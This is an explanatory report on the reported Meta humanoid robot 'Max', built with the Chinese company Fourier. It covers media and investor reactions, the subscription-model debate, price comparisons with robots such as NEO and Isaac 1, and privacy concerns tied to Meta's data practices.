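Two headlines were openly suspicious. Rakt (2026), in *Après vos données, ils seront dans votre maison*, asked French readers whether Meta, after taking their data, would now be in their homes. The summary below it is much calmer and describes a market with enormous potential. PCWPlus's Hungarian headline called it "not a reassuring thought" that Zuckerberg was making humanoids with the Chinese, but the article gives no reason for the alarm.

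Public opinion is harder to judge, and there is no known survey about Max. Readers of the technology site Slashdot argued about home robots in September 2025, more than a year before the news. One wanted to ban robots that do basic chores because they would make people lazy, and another replied that people with injuries need them. A third joked that Aunt Gertrude could pay $4 to have the robot ask why you never call. A few comments on one site are poor evidence of public opinion, though the joke anticipated the later argument about how such a robot would make money.

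### Chinese business media and investors

Chinese business media paid more attention to Fourier. 钛媒体 named the company first in its headline and presented it as helping Meta, while TechNode gave a short, neutral account in English. 凤凰网 covered Fourier's shortage of money, and the Global Times used the project to argue that the American and Chinese industries need each other.

For investors, BigGo ファイナンス saw almost no near-term financial effect and thought the more important signal was that Meta might concentrate on software and rely on outside companies for hardware. It also expected NVIDIA to benefit, since another large company had chosen its computer for a humanoid. This is a news site's interpretation, not a bank's forecast, but arithmetic supports the first point. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion. Selling 100,000 robots a year at $20,000 each would bring in $2 billion, or about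 1 percent of that.

No reliable source connects a change in Meta's share price to the news. The Information published the story on a Saturday, when American stock markets were closed, so any reaction on Monday would have been mixed with reactions to other weekend news.

### The subscription argument

Lance Ulanoff made the best-known case against the business model in a November 3 opinion article for TechRadar, *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse*. He argued that Tesla, Figure, Meta and others are racing to put robots in homes because they and their AI partners "desperately need consumers to adopt" AI systems that are becoming less popular, and that only wide adoption would justify the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending. The Turkish technology site Webtekno was more explicit in *Meta, Yeni Bir İnsansı Robot Üzerinde Çalışıyor*, saying the plan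 is to tie people to monthly subscriptions so that they finance the AI revolution themselves.

The argument depends on people being more willing to pay for a robot's AI than for a chatbot. Many people see no reason to pay for a chatbot, but most would like somebody else to do the laundry. If the robot needs Meta's AI to do it, the owner has to keep paying. Cancelling would mean losing more than an app, because the owner would still have a 48-kilogram robot but it would no longer do the laundry. With income from those payments, Meta could afford to make little or no profit on the robot itself.

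Ulanoff's main evidence is Bosworth's phrase "a physical embodiment of Muse". He takes it to describe what Max will be, although Bosworth was reportedly talking about humanoids in general and Meta says it has no plan to sell the prototypes.

Better evidence came ten days before the leak, when Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects the Muse agent to earn more per user than the company's apps do. That goal is less ambitious than it sounds, because a $20 monthly subscription would exceed Meta's 2023 revenue per Facebook user in the United States and Canada, which was about $227, or $19 a month. Meta has not published regional figures for later years. Muse also shops and books travel, so the money could come from commissions instead.

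Zuckerberg has left both possibilities open. On an earnings call in April 2025, he said that Meta's AI assistant could eventually show product recommendations or ads, and that people who wanted more computing power could pay for a premium service. Since 2023, Meta has sold a subscription called Meta Verified, which includes a badge and account support. Europeans can also pay to use Facebook and Instagram without ads. But advertising still brings in 98 percent of Meta's revenue, according to a Fortune (2026) report on the company's plan to sell cloud computing, another way to earn money from its AI spending.

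The weak point in the theory is the size of the fee. Suppose Meta sold each robot for $2,000 less than it cost to make and charged $20 a month for the AI. It would need

$2,000 / $20 = 100 months

to recover the loss, or more than eight years, without counting the cost of running the AI. At $100 a month it would need 20 months. A subscription could therefore pay for a cheap robot only if the fee were well above the price of an ordinary chatbot. Meta's own glasses are a counterexample too, since the Ray-Ban Meta glasses launched with AI features and no monthly fee.

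### What home robots cost

The best available price comparison is NEO, the humanoid from 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch announcement, offered it for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik gave the same two prices in July 2026, and Newsroom America still listed NEO at $20,000 in October. The number of monthly payments that equals the purchase price is

$20,000 / $499 ≈ 40.1

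After 40 payments, or three years and four months, a subscriber has paid $19,960. The 41st payment takes the total above the purchase price.

The subscriber still doesn't own the robot at that point. The $499 isn't a payment plan, and customers pay until they return the machine, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. Merritt (2026) gives the minimum term as six months in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, so the smallest possible bill is $2,994. Buyers get priority delivery and a three-year warranty, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

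The break-even point moves from 40 months to about 44 if the buyer could have earned 5 percent interest on the $20,000, and to 30 if the buyer can later sell the robot for $5,000. But home robots are improving quickly, so a 2026 model may be worth very little by 2029. Renting is probably better for anyone unsure whether NEO will be useful.

| Robot | Purchase price | Monthly fee | Payments needed to exceed the price | Availability |
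|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | $20,000 | $499 | 41 | Pre-orders; first US deliveries promised for 2026 |
| Isaac 1 (Weave Robotics) | $7,999 | $449 | 18 | Pre-orders since July 2026 |
| Voxel (Tuesday Labs) | $20,000, projected | Not reported | n/a | $200 deposits; deliveries in 2028 or later |
| H2 (Unitree) | $29,900 | Not reported | n/a | Listed price for a full-size humanoid |

PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) lists the prices for Isaac 1, which folds laundry and tidies rooms. Isaac 1 costs less than half as much as NEO to buy, but its monthly fee is only $50 lower, so renting it makes sense only for a fairly short time.

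Fortune (2025) compared NEO with a human housekeeper, who charges about $170 to $220 per visit in the United States. At the higher rate, weekly visits would cost as much as NEO's $20,000 purchase price after 91 weeks. NEO's $499 monthly fee would pay for between two and three visits. A housekeeper can also clean the bathroom, which, according to Merritt, NEO can do only when a 1X employee controls it remotely.

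NEO's price gives the subscription theory only limited support. It shows that a robot maker thinks people will accept a large monthly bill. But the $499 monthly fee replaces the purchase price, whereas the hidden cost Ulanoff warns about would presumably be added to it. 1X's announcement mentions no separate charge for the AI.

### Hardware, licensing or advertising?

Selling robots at a profit is the simplest alternative, and it could earn far more per customer than an AI subscription. Unitree's average price and margin imply a gross profit of about $15,000 per robot, which a $20 monthly fee would take more than 62 years to match. Fees matter more than hardware profit only once competition has pushed prices close to costs, as it has for many phones. That may well happen to humanoids, given how many Chinese companies make them, but it would take years.

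Meta may also be unable to build a robot as cheaply as Unitree. At NEO's rental price, a robot that costs $10,000 to make would pay for itself in 20 months. One with $46,000 of parts, the estimate for Tesla's Optimus with Chinese suppliers, would take nearly eight years and would probably wear out first.

PhoneArena and others reported in 2025 that Meta planned to license software to other manufacturers. That would avoid this risk because those companies would pay for the factories, but it doesn't settle how Meta would make money. Google lets phone makers use basic Android for free and earns money from search ads and its app store. A Meta platform for robots could likewise depend on subscriptions or advertising.

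Ads and shopping commissions could supplement the robot's purchase price but not replace it. Advertising is Meta's strongest business, and a household robot could notice when supplies such as detergent run low, but at $227 a year in ad revenue, Meta would need 88 years to cover a $20,000 body. If the robot also ordered $10,000 of groceries a year and Meta kept 2 percent, that would add $200 a year.

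If Meta ever sells a robot, it therefore seems most likely that customers would pay for the body, all at once or in monthly installments, and that some would pay extra for better AI. Ulanoff is probably right that Meta wants the robot to bring people to Muse, but he has less reason to think that the fee for Muse would be the main source of profit.

### What a robot could record at home

A robot that responds to people across a room, as Meta reportedly wants, has to listen for speech most of the time and find faces in its camera images. It would also need a map of the home to get around.

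This equipment could record much more than a request to clear the table. The cameras could capture the medicines on a shelf, the brands in the fridge, an open bank statement, or a child getting dressed. A company could use the audio and the time of day to work out who lives in the home, when they sleep and whether they argue. Visitors would appear in the recordings without having agreed to anything. It isn't publicly known what Max stores or sends to Meta, but an ordinary broadband connection could easily upload video. One camera stream at 2 megabits per second comes to about 7 gigabytes in eight hours.

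In July 2026, Kim Komando's consumer technology show warned in *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger* that the fine print for household robots may allow a person to look through their cameras. The warning would apply to any company that uses teleoperation, though it wasn't about Meta.

According to The Robot Report, 1X has promised "no go" zones that NEO never enters and the ability to blur people's faces. These measures are sensible, but customers still have to trust the company, because the robot's own software needs a map of the home and a clear view of the people in it.

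### Why critics distrust Meta in particular

Meta's history makes the objection stronger. In 2018 it emerged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it. The Federal Trade Commission fined Meta $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of privacy. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of facial recognition without consent, a case especially relevant to a robot that has to recognize who is talking to it.

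Meta has also tried to sell a home camera before. Portal, a video-calling screen from 2018, had a camera that followed people around the room. The company first told journalists that it wouldn't use data from Portal for advertising, then corrected itself, saying that information such as how often people made calls could influence the ads they saw. Portal came with a lens cover and a microphone switch. It never became popular, and Meta stopped making it for consumers in 2022.

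Meta has not publicly answered the privacy objection to Max. Its policies for smart glasses are the best guide to how it might handle privacy with a robot. A light on the glasses shows when the wearer is taking a picture or video, and the camera is supposed to stop working if someone covers the light. Meta says it doesn't train AI on photos and videos that stay on the wearer's phone, but it may use those that people send to its AI. Since April 2025, it has stored recordings of voice commands for up to a year by default. Wearers can delete them, but they have to switch off voice control to stop Meta from storing them.

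In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contract workers in Kenya had seen intimate footage from the glasses while labeling data for Meta's AI. Meta replied that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI, and that it first filters the material to protect privacy. The workers said the filters didn't always work.

Most of these rules would be of little use for a robot. A recording light is informative on glasses because they record only some of the time, but a walking robot has to keep its cameras on to avoid bumping into people, so its light would never go out. There would also be no distinction between private photos and those sent to the AI, because the AI needs every image to decide where to step. Meta would have to make a different promise, for example that the robot processes video on board and deletes it within seconds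 unless the owner agrees to share it. Max's NVIDIA computer makes this technically possible for tasks that a smaller model can handle, but Meta would lose recordings of people doing chores, which it wants for training its models.

Advertising is another concern. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see, except in a few places such as the European Union and Britain. It excludes sensitive subjects such as health and religion. If Meta extended this policy to a robot, it could use a request to put away running shoes to choose ads, but it would exclude a request to fetch cough syrup because that concerns health.

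### Distrust of Meta and distrust of Fourier

PCWPlus's headline treats Zuckerberg and "the Chinese" as a single danger. Rakt's headline concerns only what Meta might do with people's data. Hintze objects to the partner, citing dependence on a Chinese company and the risk of data leaks and remote access.

These problems need different solutions. Moving production to Texas would remove Fourier's chance to tamper with the hardware, but Meta could still collect as much data as before. If Meta promised never to use the recordings for ads, any hidden flaw in a joint's electronics would remain. Meta could collect data openly, under terms the owner had accepted, while Fourier would need Meta's permission or a secret way in. There is no public evidence that Fourier has built a secret way into Max.

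For an ordinary family, Meta's own data collection is the more certain risk, because the company already stores voice recordings from its glasses by default. An intruder is much less likely to take control of the robot remotely, but could use its hands to do more harm.
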